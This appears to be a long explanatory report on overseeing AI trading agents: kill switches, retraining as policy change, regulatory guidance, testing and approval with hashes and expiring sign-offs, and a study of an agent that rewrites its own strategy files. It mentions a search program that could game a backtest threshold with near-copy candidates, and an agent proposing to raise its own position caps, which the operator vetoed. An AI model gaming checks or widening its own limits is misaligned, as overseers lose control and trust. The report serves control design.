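A circuit breaker would also halt a crash caused by AI once prices had fallen far enough. A new switch would be useful mainly if it acted earlier, or if it stopped only AI agents and let people continue trading. Stopping only AI agents would require a rule for which orders count as AI orders. Orders that an agent sends itself are easy to classify, but it is harder to decide whether to count those from a trader who follows a model's forecast.

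### Objections to a market-wide switch

A kill switch triggered by "faulty" models could miss the problem it was built for. The Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could strain markets even when each one works as intended. If 50 agents receive the same bad news and all sell within their limits, an official may find no fault in any of them. A trigger based on prices or trading volumes avoids this problem but makes the switch similar to an ordinary circuit breaker.

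Officials might also not understand the agents well enough to judge them. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He recommends giving central banks simpler and more robust rules and dividing markets so that a human fallback remains. His argument also favors a simple trigger, since it implies that officials may be unable to diagnose an agent's behavior during a crash.

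Stopping the agents could make a fall in prices worse. If they supply 60% of buy orders, switching them off leaves sellers with the other 40%. Brunnermeier's human fallback would help only if enough people were still ready to trade, and firms may not pay for traders they rarely need. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. National borders also limit the switch, because a British authority could stop trading on British venues while the same agents kept selling elsewhere.

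*Agents of Change, Indeed*, a commentary on Breeden's speech, questions whether the switch should be a priority and argues that the Bank's own cybersecurity tests reveal more urgent weaknesses in basic security. Its claim that the Bank "admitted" it cannot stop an AI-driven crash goes further than Breeden did. Security still matters for the switch's design, because an attacker who gained control of a market-wide switch could halt trading.

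There may also be few trading agents to stop at present. In a survey of 196 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover every kind of work, not just trading. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned uses. A few large firms could still account for much of a market's trading, so the share of firms using agents is a poor guide to the possible damage.

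Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. Because trading agents are little used, regulators have time to test possible triggers in simulations, which would be much harder during a crash.

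## When does retraining count as a change of policy?

Retraining a model on new data changes the policy, even though the code, data sources and goal stay the same. This is because it replaces the model's weights, which are part of the policy. Unless something outside the model limits what the new weights can do, retraining therefore belongs in tier 4, where a person must approve each change.

### Five kinds of change

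Suppose a component buys 1,000 shares of a stock whenever

*f*(*x*; *w*) > *k*

where *x* is the latest market data, *w* the model's weights, *f* the price forecast they produce and *k* a threshold of 0.30%. The firm trained the model toward an objective, in this case the smallest forecasting error.

| Change | Example | What it can do to trading | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input data (*x*) | This morning's prices arrive | The component buys or waits, as its policy prescribes | None, because the policy is the same |
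| Recalibrated parameter (*k*) | The threshold falls from 0.30% to 0.28% | More purchases | 3, within an approved range |
| Retrained weights (*w*) | Staff fit the model to the last two years of prices | It may buy stocks it used to avoid, and avoid ones it used to buy | 4 |
| Rewritten strategy rule | The component may also sell borrowed shares when the forecast is below −0.30% | A new kind of trade with new risks | 4 |
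| New objective | Training aims for the highest profit instead of the smallest error | Larger bets, or tactics that nobody intended | 4 |

New data can change a component's behavior even if nobody changes its policy. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, calls the range of data used to fit a model its "operating boundaries". The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* tells firms to assume that a model is riskier outside these boundaries. If a stock never moved more than 3% a day in the training data, the model's forecast may be meaningless on a day when the stock falls 12%. No approval gate will catch this, so the firm depends on its order limits and monitoring. A new data source is a different kind of change. If a replacement feed quotes prices in pence instead of pounds, every price the model receives is 100 times too high.

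Recalibration is easier to control because its effect is often predictable. For the same forecasts, lowering the threshold *k* can add purchases but never remove any. If the firm tests thresholds of 0.25% and 0.35%, any threshold between them will produce a number of purchases between the two results. Profit may fall outside the range of the two results, so the firm should also test some thresholds in between.

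A neural network can have millions of weights, and a reviewer cannot say what range would be safe for any one of them, so checking weights against approved ranges cannot show that retraining left the policy unchanged. Similar accuracy before and after retraining cannot show this either. Two models that each predict the direction of the price correctly on 55% of days could disagree on as many as 90% of days, if both are right on 10% of days and only one is right on each of the others.

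A new objective can reverse a component's choices without any new information. Suppose one trade earns a certain $100, and another has equal chances of earning $400 and losing $150. The second has the higher expected profit, $125. If the objective subtracts half of the possible loss from the expected profit, the second trade scores $50 and the component picks the first. Removing that penalty would change every such choice. In a language-model agent, the prompt often contains both the rules and the objective, so a one-line edit to the prompt can be a policy change.

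### What is a material change?

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the behavior, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. Firms must test after every such change, and must timestamp, approve and record it. ESMA lists six types of change after which firms should consider retesting. The last column places each type on the six-tier scale, which is not ESMA's.

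| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Tier if the system initiates it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way to determine price, timing or quantity | 4 |
| Execution behavior | Different order types, order splitting or routing | 4, or 3 if the firm has approved the options in advance |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | 4 |
| Risk controls | Different thresholds, kill-switch logic or alert triggers | 5 |
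| External dependencies | A new provider or data feed, or changes to trading systems or access | 4 |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | 4 |

The list is less strict than the definition, because ESMA presents it as good practice and does not state that every retraining is material. But the definition depends on whether a change *may* alter behavior, and a firm cannot know that new weights leave behavior unchanged until it compares the old and new versions. It therefore has to test a retrained model even to show that the change was immaterial.

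Read literally, the definition would also cover moving the threshold from 0.300% to 0.299%. ESMA probably does not intend this, because it separately warns that minor recalibrations could accumulate into a material change, which implies that one alone need not be material. The firm has to decide which recalibrations count as minor, and an approved range is one way to record that decision.

### Small changes that add up

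Suppose a firm requires a review if a component's usual order size changes by more than 5% in a week. The component starts at 1,000 shares and raises the size by 2% every week.

| Week | Order size | Change since the previous week | Change since the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1,040 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 1,061 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,219 | 2% | 22% |
| 52 | 2,800 | 2% | 180% |

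The weekly check never requires a review. Applying the same 5% threshold to the change since the last approved version would require one in week 3. That comparison also avoids needless reviews, because a setting that rises 2% one week and falls 2% the next stays close to where it started.

ESMA's warning about accumulated changes closely resembles one that the PRA gave banks three years earlier. Some respondents to the PRA's consultation objected that automatically retesting self-recalibrating models would take too much computing, and gave algorithmic trading as an example. In its reply, *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA dealt with recalibration and other model changes under a single principle, and still expected firms to manage the risk of an untested material change.

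According to KPMG (2023), the PRA expects firms to assess the sum of these changes over a sufficiently long period. A fixed period can still be too short. With a limit of 10% over any four weeks, the component in the table would pass every check, because four increases of 2% compound to 8.2%. By the time of the yearly self-assessment that EU firms must carry out, orders would already be 2.8 times their original size. Measuring change from the last approved version catches both slow and fast drift.

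However, each approval resets the baseline. If a reviewer accepts ten successive increases of 5%, the order size ends up 63% higher. The approval screen should therefore also show the total change since the last full test.

An approved range avoids the problem if its ends are fixed numbers. With a range of 900 to 1,100 shares, the component would reach the upper end in week 5 and stop there. A range of "5% above or below the current size" would move each time the size changed, so it would never stop the component.

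### Comparing behavior instead of parameters

A check on the size of parameter changes can miss large changes in trading. Suppose a model buys when its forecast exceeds 0.30%, and on a typical day it produces 100 forecasts above that threshold and another 80 between 0.29% and 0.30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.29% changes it by only 3.3% but increases purchases by 80%. Small changes can also compound. If a component's position depends on the product of three settings and each rises by 4%, the position grows by 12.5%, even though no setting exceeds a 5% limit on changes.

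Parameter checks can also raise false alarms. If the internal units of a neural network swap places, the list of weights looks different but the forecasts are identical.

A firm can test whether retraining has changed a component's behavior by giving the approved version and the current one the same recorded market data and comparing their orders. If the two versions place different orders in 300 of 10,000 situations, they disagree 3% of the time. The firm should also measure how much money the differing orders involve, because those 300 situations could include the largest orders. Total position, borrowing and the share of orders canceled are worth comparing too, since a component can make the same number of trades while taking far more risk.

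The test covers only the conditions in the recordings. Two versions that trade identically on 250 quiet days may behave very differently in a crash, so the recordings should include some bad days. The objection about computing is also partly right. If replaying one day takes two minutes, replaying 250 days takes more than eight hours, and a component that recalibrates every minute would change hundreds of times during the test. A firm can check the parameters after every change, which takes almost no time, and run the behavioral test on a schedule or when the total change in the parameters reaches a set size.

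### Models that learn from every trade

Some models have no settled version to test. A program that learns continuously adjusts its weights after each trade:

new weights = old weights + *η* × correction

The correction moves the weights toward values that would have produced a better result, and *η* determines how far they move. A component that updates after each of its 1,000 trades a day goes through 1,000 versions, and a person can approve at most the first. Respondents to the PRA's consultation said that such models, which change by design, are a challenge to oversee and review.

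Live learning can also make a temporary mistake permanent. If an agent learns from a price rise that its own buying caused, the error enters its weights and affects later trades in calmer markets.

A firm can respond in three ways.

| Approach | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range approved in advance | The component learns while trading, but outside software limits the effect | It adapts within minutes | Harm within the range can continue without review |
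| Periodic freezing | A copy learns from live data, and at intervals the firm freezes it, tests it and, after approval, puts it into use | A person approves a version that the firm has tested | The component is out of date between versions |
| Ban on live learning | The weights stay fixed until staff decide to retrain the model on selected past data | The firm chooses what the model learns from | It adapts slowest |

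A range works best if it limits what the model does rather than its weights. For example, a fund could keep an approved model with fixed weights and let a second model adjust each order by up to 10%. If the approved model wants 4,000 shares, the order must be between 3,600 and 4,400, whatever the second model has learned. This arrangement fits tier 3 because the adjustment acts as a single setting with fixed limits. The 10% limit must apply to the approved model's order, not yesterday's adjusted one, or the drift returns. The limit does not rule out harm. In the earlier example, two traders learned to hold back, and each cut its order from 4,000 shares to 3,000. A 10% limit would still let them cut to 3,600.

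Without such a limit, a component that rewrites all its weights while trading fits no tier. Periodic freezing brings it back into tier 4. The firm then has to choose how often to release a new version. If reviews are too rare, the component trades on outdated weights, and if they are too frequent, the reviews cost more than they save. A rough estimate of the cost per trading day is

*R*/*n* + *m* × *d* × *n*/2

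where *R* is the cost of one review, *n* the number of trading days between versions, *m* the average number of market shifts per day and *d* the daily loss from an outdated model. The last part uses *n*/2 because a shift comes, on average, halfway between two versions.

Suppose reviewing each new version costs $1,500, the market shifts once every 20 trading days, and an outdated model loses $400 a day. Releasing a new version every five days costs about $350 a day in reviews and losses, and releasing one every 20 days costs $275. The cheapest interval is about 12 days, at $245 a day. If an outdated model lost $4,000 a day, the best interval would be about four days. These estimates assume that each new version is fully adapted to the latest shift, so they overstate the benefit of frequent releases.

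A ban on learning from live trades makes sense when recent results are misleading. A component that sells options might earn $100 on each of 20 sales and learn to sell more, even though a single $9,400 loss would wipe out those gains several times over. Staff who retrain it on past data can make sure the data include such losses. For most other components, periodic freezing is a better default because the model can still learn from recent markets.

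The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement, called a "predetermined change control plan", for medical devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The idea only partly carries over to trading. Tests on past data are less reliable there because other traders may respond to a retrained component, whereas a tumor's appearance doesn't depend on the software that examines it. A trading firm that approves its own range also lacks the outside review that a manufacturer receives.

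### US and UK guidance on model risk

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. In the US, the main document was SR 11-7, from 2011, until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

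The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* doesn't define a material change or set a test for accumulated changes. It describes the usual practice, in which banks validate a model before first using it, monitor its results, and consider recalibrating or redeveloping it if performance departs meaningfully from expectations. How often they validate depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

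SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. The guidance therefore applies to a bank that retrains a price-forecasting neural network. If the bank replaces the network with a language-model agent that chooses and places the trades, the guidance no longer applies, even though the agent makes more of the decisions. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems as part of their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

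In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which creates no new requirements. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI and includes market activities. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a bank may document an agent's purpose and limits in terms the bank can test, both before deployment and again after a material change. For example, "may buy US stocks worth up to $100,000 a day" is testable, unlike "may trade prudently".

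The law firm Steptoe writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that new permissions, such as the ability to execute transactions, can materially alter an agent's risk even if the model stays the same. It also reports that a single validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications change a system's behavior. A firm that uses a vendor's language model therefore needs to know when the vendor changes it. Otherwise the vendor could in effect retrain the firm's component without the firm's approval. The firm can ask for a fixed version, or at least for notice of changes and time to test them.

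The UK's counterpart to SR 26-2 is *SS1/23*, the PRA's 2023 statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It contains the warning about accumulated recalibrations, which SR 26-2 lacks, and it has no exclusion for AI. The PRA deliberately defined "model" broadly enough to include machine-learning systems whose output is not a number, such as recommendations. It also named electronic trading systems with many interdependent parts as an example of complex systems that may count as models. If a whole trading system counts as a model, a bank would have to look for drift in the system as well as in each component, because the combined orders can change while every component stays within its own limits.

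## How should a policy change be tested and approved?

A person must approve a tier 4 change before it takes effect, and needs evidence that the change is safe. Suppose the fund wants to replace version 7 of its price-forecasting model with version 8, which staff have retrained. The table follows version 8 from proposal to full use. Its last column lists the articles of the European Commission's RTS 6 that require all or part of each step.

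| Step | What the fund does | Failure it catches | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Saves version 7, the new training data, the code and the reason for the change | Nobody can rebuild version 8 or say how it differs | Article 5 |
| 2. Train apart | Fits version 8 on computers that cannot send orders | An unfinished model trades by accident | Article 7 |
| 3. Test | Runs version 8 on unseen data, on past crashes and against the exchange's systems | The model has memorized the past, fails under stress or misreads the exchange's messages | Articles 5 to 7 |
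| 4. Shadow run | Feeds version 8 live data and records its orders without sending them | The backtest relied on data that arrive too late in live trading | – |
| 5. Review | Has someone who did not build version 8 examine the evidence | The developer has missed or hidden a problem | Article 11 |
| 6. Approve | Authorizes those exact files for five trading days | Someone edits the model after the review | Article 5 |
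| 7. Release small | Lets version 8 trade within tight limits | Real orders affect the price or fill differently than expected | Article 8 |
| 8. Keep a way back | Keeps version 7 ready to take over | A fault appears only at full size | – |

These articles do not mention shadow runs, expiring approvals or a stored previous version, so the sequence goes further than they do.

### Recording, training and testing

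Article 5 requires firms to record when they made a material change to their trading software, who made it, who approved it and what it was. For a retrained model, the fund should also keep the training data, since nobody can reproduce the weights from the code alone.

Article 7 requires firms to test in an environment separate from the one they trade in. They can use an exchange's or a vendor's test system but remain fully responsible for the testing. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Article 6 also requires conformance tests, which check that the algorithm interacts correctly with the exchange's order matching and data feed, but not whether its trades are profitable.

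To test the forecasts, the fund can divide its past prices into three parts. It fits candidate models on the oldest part, chooses among them on the middle part and tests the winner once on the newest. If the winner fails and staff adjust it until it passes, they have used the newest part to choose a model, so those prices no longer count as unseen. This division also keeps the most recent prices out of training, although they are usually the reason for retraining. If staff then refit the chosen model on all the data, the new weights have not been backtested, which makes the shadow run and the small release more important.

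The backtesting software is another source of error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for overfitting and still show materially different results in different software. For example, one program might assume that the fund buys at the closing price that triggered the signal, and another that it buys at the next morning's opening price. The fund should run versions 7 and 8 through the same program, or it may mistake a difference in software for an improvement in the model.

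### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

Staff rarely train only one candidate. They try different settings, inputs and training periods, and propose the one with the best backtest. Suppose they try 20 candidates, all worthless, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 100 candidates, it is above 99%. A reviewer who sees only the winner's backtest can't tell whether the winner was the only candidate or the luckiest of 100.

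Language models have made such searches cheap. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote trading strategies, tested them on past prices and revised them, with up to 100 candidates per search. A full search took between 28 and 80 minutes and cost about $2 with one model and $7 with the other. The system reported a strategy in all 16 searches that had no correction for luck. In 36 of the 37 searches with a correction built in, it reported that it had found nothing it could certify.

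None of the selected strategies, including the one that passed the correction, had returns that Gençay could distinguish from zero on later data that the searches had not used. However, most of the tests covered only about four years of this data, which is too short to detect a modest advantage. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before one can be 99.9% confident that its performance is not noise. The correction may therefore have rejected some strategies that were slightly profitable.

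### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so it rewards steady profits. Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), which compares a backtest with the best result that luck would be expected to produce. In the form that *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses, it is

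DSR = Φ[(*S* − *S*₀) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − *g*₃ × *S* + (*g*₄ − 1) × *S*²/4)]

*S*₀ = √*V* × [(1 − *γ*) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))]

Here *S* is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio and *T* is the number of daily returns. *N* is the number of candidates tried, *V* is the variance of Sharpe ratios among worthless candidates, and *S*₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected among *N* such candidates. The skewness *g*₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *g*₄ rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, *γ* is about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718.

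Suppose version 8 has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over 1,001 trading days, about four years, and its returns follow a normal distribution (*g*₃ = 0, *g*₄ = 3). The daily ratio *S* is then 0.076, and *V* is about 1/1,000.

| Candidates tried | Yearly Sharpe ratio expected of the luckiest | DSR of version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 69% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 44% |

The same backtest is strong evidence if version 8 was the only candidate, but almost no evidence if version 8 was the best of 100. A DSR of 69% means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only *S*₀ would score below version 8's result 69% of the time, not that the model has a 69% chance of being good. A fund that required a DSR of at least 95% would accept version 8 only in the first row.

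Short records raise the threshold steeply. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 trials and only 139 test days, which put *S*₀ for one of its strategies at 0.26 daily, or about 4.1 annualized. The daily threshold was far above the daily Sharpe ratio of any strategy it tested.

### How a search can lower its own threshold

The formula treats the candidates as independent, but many are near-copies of one another. In Gençay's searches, about 100 candidates were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. With seven independent candidates, the chance that at least one worthless candidate passes is 30%, compared with 99% for 100. Using the full count is therefore too strict in this respect.

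Near-copies can also make the threshold too low. Firms often estimate *V* from the spread of the candidates' own scores, and near-copies with average scores reduce that spread. Suppose the 20 candidates in the example have a threshold of 0.95, and the search adds 80 more that all score exactly the average. The higher count would by itself raise the threshold by a third, but the smaller spread lowers it to about 0.56. A program rewarded for passing the test could learn to produce such candidates.

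Gençay proposes setting a minimum for *V* before the search starts, or never letting the threshold fall during a search. The fund could also calculate *V* from the length of the record, as *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* does, so that extra candidates do not change it. All of these methods require an accurate count, so software that neither the search nor the developer can edit should log every backtest, including those of candidates that staff discarded after a quick look.

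### What a shadow run can show

During the shadow run, version 7 keeps trading while version 8 receives the same live data and sends its orders only to a log. Each evening, staff can replay the day's recorded data through the backtesting software. If version 8 produced 40 orders in the shadow run and 46 in the replay, the two setups differ in some way. For example, a data feed may arrive a minute later in live trading than in the backtest.

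A shadow run of ordinary length is too short to reveal much about profit. Over 20 trading days, luck alone gives the annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a worthless model would score above 3 about one time in five. The fund also can't learn how the market would react to the orders, because they never reach the market. It should judge the run by whether version 8 behaves as the tests predicted.

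### Who reviews the change

Article 11 requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change before it goes live. The depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change. The firm must also tell compliance, risk management and the traders in charge of the algorithm about any change in what its systems do. Article 5 separately requires a designated person to authorize the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that leads to order execution.

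Neither article requires this person to be independent of the developer, although Article 1 does require firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance. A reviewer who helped build version 8 may share the developer's assumptions or benefit from the version's approval. An independent reviewer should receive the log of all candidates, the failed tests and a comparison of the orders that versions 7 and 8 would place. The reviewer should also rebuild version 8 from the recorded data and code to check that the files came from the process the developer describes.

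In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, found that most firms had documented deployment procedures and a clear definition of a material change. Many algorithms needed approval from several business areas, and many firms scrutinised an algorithm much more closely when it entered a new market. Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multifirm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists examples of poor practice, including unclear testing procedures and staff who did not understand how outside suppliers had developed their algorithms. A reviewer without that understanding would have to rely on the supplier's account of its tests.

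### Tying approval to a fingerprint

If an approval identifies a model only as "version 8", the fund could end up trading with a different model under that name. Staff could fix a small bug after the review and keep the same name, or copy the wrong file to the trading system. The fund can prevent this by identifying the approved file with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes even one of a million weights, the fingerprint no longer matches.

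The fingerprint has to cover the component's whole policy, including its settings and any prompt, along with the code and the versions of supporting software. It can't cover a vendor's language model if the fund doesn't hold the weights. In that case, the fund can ask the vendor for a fixed version and regularly check the model's answers to a standard set of market situations.

The approval should also expire, because the market keeps changing after the tests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends the same combination for AI agents that manage computer systems. Each approval is tied to a hash of the exact action and is valid for a limited time, so that nobody can reuse it for another action.

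When the fund applies the change, software should repeat three checks:

- The new files match the approved fingerprint.
- The version now in use is still the one on which the proposal was based.
- The approval has not expired.

The check on the current version prevents one change from undoing another. Suppose two teams start from version 7. One team removes a faulty price feed, and the fund puts the result into use as version 7.1. The other team retrains version 7 with the faulty feed still in place, and a reviewer approves that work before the feed is removed. If the fund then installs the retrained model, the faulty feed returns, even though both changes were approved and the files match their fingerprints. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that voids a proposal if the current strategy file differs by even one byte from the file the proposal was based on.

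A fingerprint shows that the files are the approved ones. If the reviewer approved a bad model, the check will faithfully install it.

### Small limits and a way back

Article 8 requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. The introduction to RTS 6 adds that these limits should be cautious and that firms should monitor a newly deployed algorithm more closely. For version 8, the fund might allow ten stocks instead of 200, orders of up to 200 shares instead of 2,000, and one exchange. Staff, not the component, then raise the limits in stages.

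Small orders reveal some faults at little cost, but they don't show how much large orders will cost. If every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $0.10, an order for 200 shares raises it by $0.02, while an order for 2,000 raises it by $0.20, equal to the entire 0.4% rise that the model forecast for a $50 share. A strategy can be profitable throughout the small release and lose money at full size, so the fund should compare trading costs with the forecast price rise at every stage.

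If version 8 fails, the fund should be able to return to version 7 within seconds. Staff need to rehearse this, since the old version may not be able to read a new data format or have a record of positions that version 8 opened. Going back can also make the failure worse. When Knight Capital tried it, staff removed the new code from seven servers, but incoming orders still carried the setting that activated the faulty old code, so the problem spread to those servers.

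### Two Sigma: changes that nobody approved

Two Sigma, a US investment firm, trades for its clients with computer models. In January 2025, the SEC ordered it to pay $90 million in civil penalties. According to the order, employees had recognized by March 2019 weaknesses in the firm's models that could harm clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Many employees could edit a database that held the models' settings, so they could change how a model traded after the firm had approved it. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

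The SEC later sued Jian Wu, the developer it held responsible, and prosecutors announced criminal charges against him the same day. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023, which made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, although he told the firm that their forecasts were unique. The firm then bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them. The SEC also alleges that Wu received millions of dollars in incentive pay because of the scheme.

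A model that copies another model's forecasts is harmful even if those forecasts are good. Suppose a fund buys $50,000 of a stock for each model that expects it to rise. Two independent models that agree justify a $100,000 position, but if one copies the other, the fund doubles its bet based on a single forecast. A backtest of the copy alone would look as good as the original's, so the reviewer should also measure how closely a new model's forecasts match those already in use.

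Checking fingerprints only at deployment would not have stopped changes to models already in use. Software that compared the current settings with the approved ones every day could have caught the first edit within a day, provided that the developer could not also edit the list of approved fingerprints. Forbidding a component from rewriting its policy is of little use if its developer can rewrite it unnoticed. People who build models should therefore not have permission to change the copies used for trading, and the software that installs changes should accept only approved files, whoever submits them.

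### What waiting costs

While version 8 waits, version 7 keeps trading. If testing takes two trading days, the shadow run ten and the review one, and the outdated model costs the fund $400 a day, the delay costs $5,200. Whether a particular step is worth its delay depends on

*p* × *c* × *L* − *d* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that version 8 has a serious fault, *c* the share of such faults that the step catches, *L* the loss from an undetected fault, *d* the daily cost of delay and *D* the number of days the step adds.

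Suppose a policy change has a 5% chance of causing a fault that would cost $100,000. If a five-day shadow run catches 80% of such faults, it saves an expected $4,000 and costs $2,000 in delay. A 20-day run that catches 95% saves $4,750 but costs $8,000. The shorter run is better here, because most technical faults show up in the first few days.

The daily cost of delay is uncertain. The fund estimates it by comparing the two versions' backtests, and version 8's result is probably inflated because staff chose it as the best of many candidates. If the true difference is $200 a day instead of $400, every delay costs half as much.

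The fund can also limit the cost of waiting by stopping version 7 or reducing how much it trades. If version 7 is losing money outright, stopping it is a better alternative to waiting than installing an untested replacement. Stopping has its own costs, such as those of closing positions or leaving clients' orders unfilled, but they are usually easier to estimate than the loss from an unknown fault.

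Some of the waiting takes up no trading time. Zhang's agent proposes changes after the market closes, so much of an overnight wait falls outside trading hours. During the period when a person had to approve changes, the median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, 80.7 hours, included a weekend. The fund can also have the reviewer read the code and test results during the shadow run.

Urgent repairs need a shorter procedure that the firm has agreed on in advance. Article 11 ties the depth of the review to the size of the change, so a one-line fix can receive a quick review, but an urgent change may be large. An emergency procedure could skip the shadow run but keep the second person's approval, the fingerprint check and the small limits. The checks take seconds, and the limits cap the damage if the repair is wrong.

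## What happened when a trading agent rewrote its own rules?

AllPath, the personal trading agent whose approval waits appear above, reviews its own trading every night and proposes changes to its strategies. Zhang and co-author Meng Li ran it under two arrangements between August and October 2026. For two and a half weeks, a person had to approve every change from the review. For the next five weeks, these changes took effect without approval if they passed checks made by code. On the six-tier scale, the first arrangement is tier 4. The second fits no tier, because the agent rewrote its policy within fixed limits without prior approval of the result.

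The agent traded US shares and options in a paper account, which uses live prices but simulated money. It also managed a "shadow" account, a ledger that mirrored the real holdings of the operator, Zhang, and never sent an order.

### What the agent could change

Each strategy is a text file with four main parts. The thesis explains why the account holds the stock, and the rules state when to buy or sell. The authorization determines what happens when a rule is triggered, such as notifying the operator, preparing an order for approval or trading automatically. The status shows whether the strategy is live.

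The example file covers the chipmaker Nvidia. One rule is to buy $8,000 of stock if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Another is to sell all the shares if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code checks the rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes without using a language model, so the nightly review can affect trades only by changing the files.

The review starts after the market closes. A language model, Claude Opus 5 in this study, receives the full text of the strategies and a code-generated summary of the day's trades and price movements. It can look up more data in up to 12 rounds of tool use, but it has no tool for placing orders or approving anything. It then writes a report and may propose a revision.

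Before a revision takes effect, code checks that the current file is identical to the one the agent worked from, that the version number has gone up, and that only the thesis and rules have changed. The last check prevents changes to the strategy's authorization and status, so the agent can propose moving a stop-loss from $140 to $150, but it can't switch a strategy from approved to automatic trading or take it out of monitoring.

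This freeze covers less than tier 5 does. Only the operator could change the limits on order value and the number of trades a day, but AllPath also had position caps in its strategy rules, where a revision could raise them. A firm using the six-tier scale would have to move those caps somewhere the agent can't change them.

The agent could also change its own memory without approval in both periods. By the end of the study, it had written 141 "lessons" for the paper account, plus notes on stocks and strategies. Code logged each entry and screened it for text that resembled planted instructions. The memory can't trigger a trade, but it can influence later proposals. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of trading agents run by the authors' own company, describes an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy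 and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

### A position cap that never applied

The nightly review produced six proposals between August 11 and 27, and all six passed the code checks. The operator approved four and rejected two, after a median wait of 8.8 hours.

The first proposal corrected an error in a newly entered Nvidia strategy. The file expressed the stock's weight in the account as a decimal, so $20,000 of Nvidia in a $100,000 account had a weight of 0.2. But one rule allowed purchases as long as the weight was below 12, which was intended to mean 12%. Nvidia's weight would be only 1 even if the account held nothing else, so this cap could never block a purchase. The limit on each order still applied, but repeated orders could build up a large position.

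The agent detected the mismatch and proposed decimal caps, including 0.16 and 0.2. The same proposal deleted a rule for buying on upward momentum, because a purchase that day had raised the average cost of the holding by 2.4%. The operator approved both changes together, although the new caps fixed an obvious mistake while deleting the rule changed the strategy. Separate proposals would have let the operator accept the caps and still question the deletion.

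This is good evidence that a nightly review can find a real fault, but not that finding it required a language model, since a line of code that rejects any weight above 1 would catch the same error every time.

### Two purchases that the operator vetoed

The rejected proposals, on August 21 and 27, concerned Nvidia and another chipmaker, TSMC. Both strategies planned to buy in steps as the price fell, but the shares had risen too far above the planned prices for those purchases to happen. The agent proposed an extra purchase near the current price of each stock and, for Nvidia, also proposed raising the position caps. Its stated reason was that the price was returning to a level where buyers had stepped in before, so the purchase would not be buying just because the price had risen.

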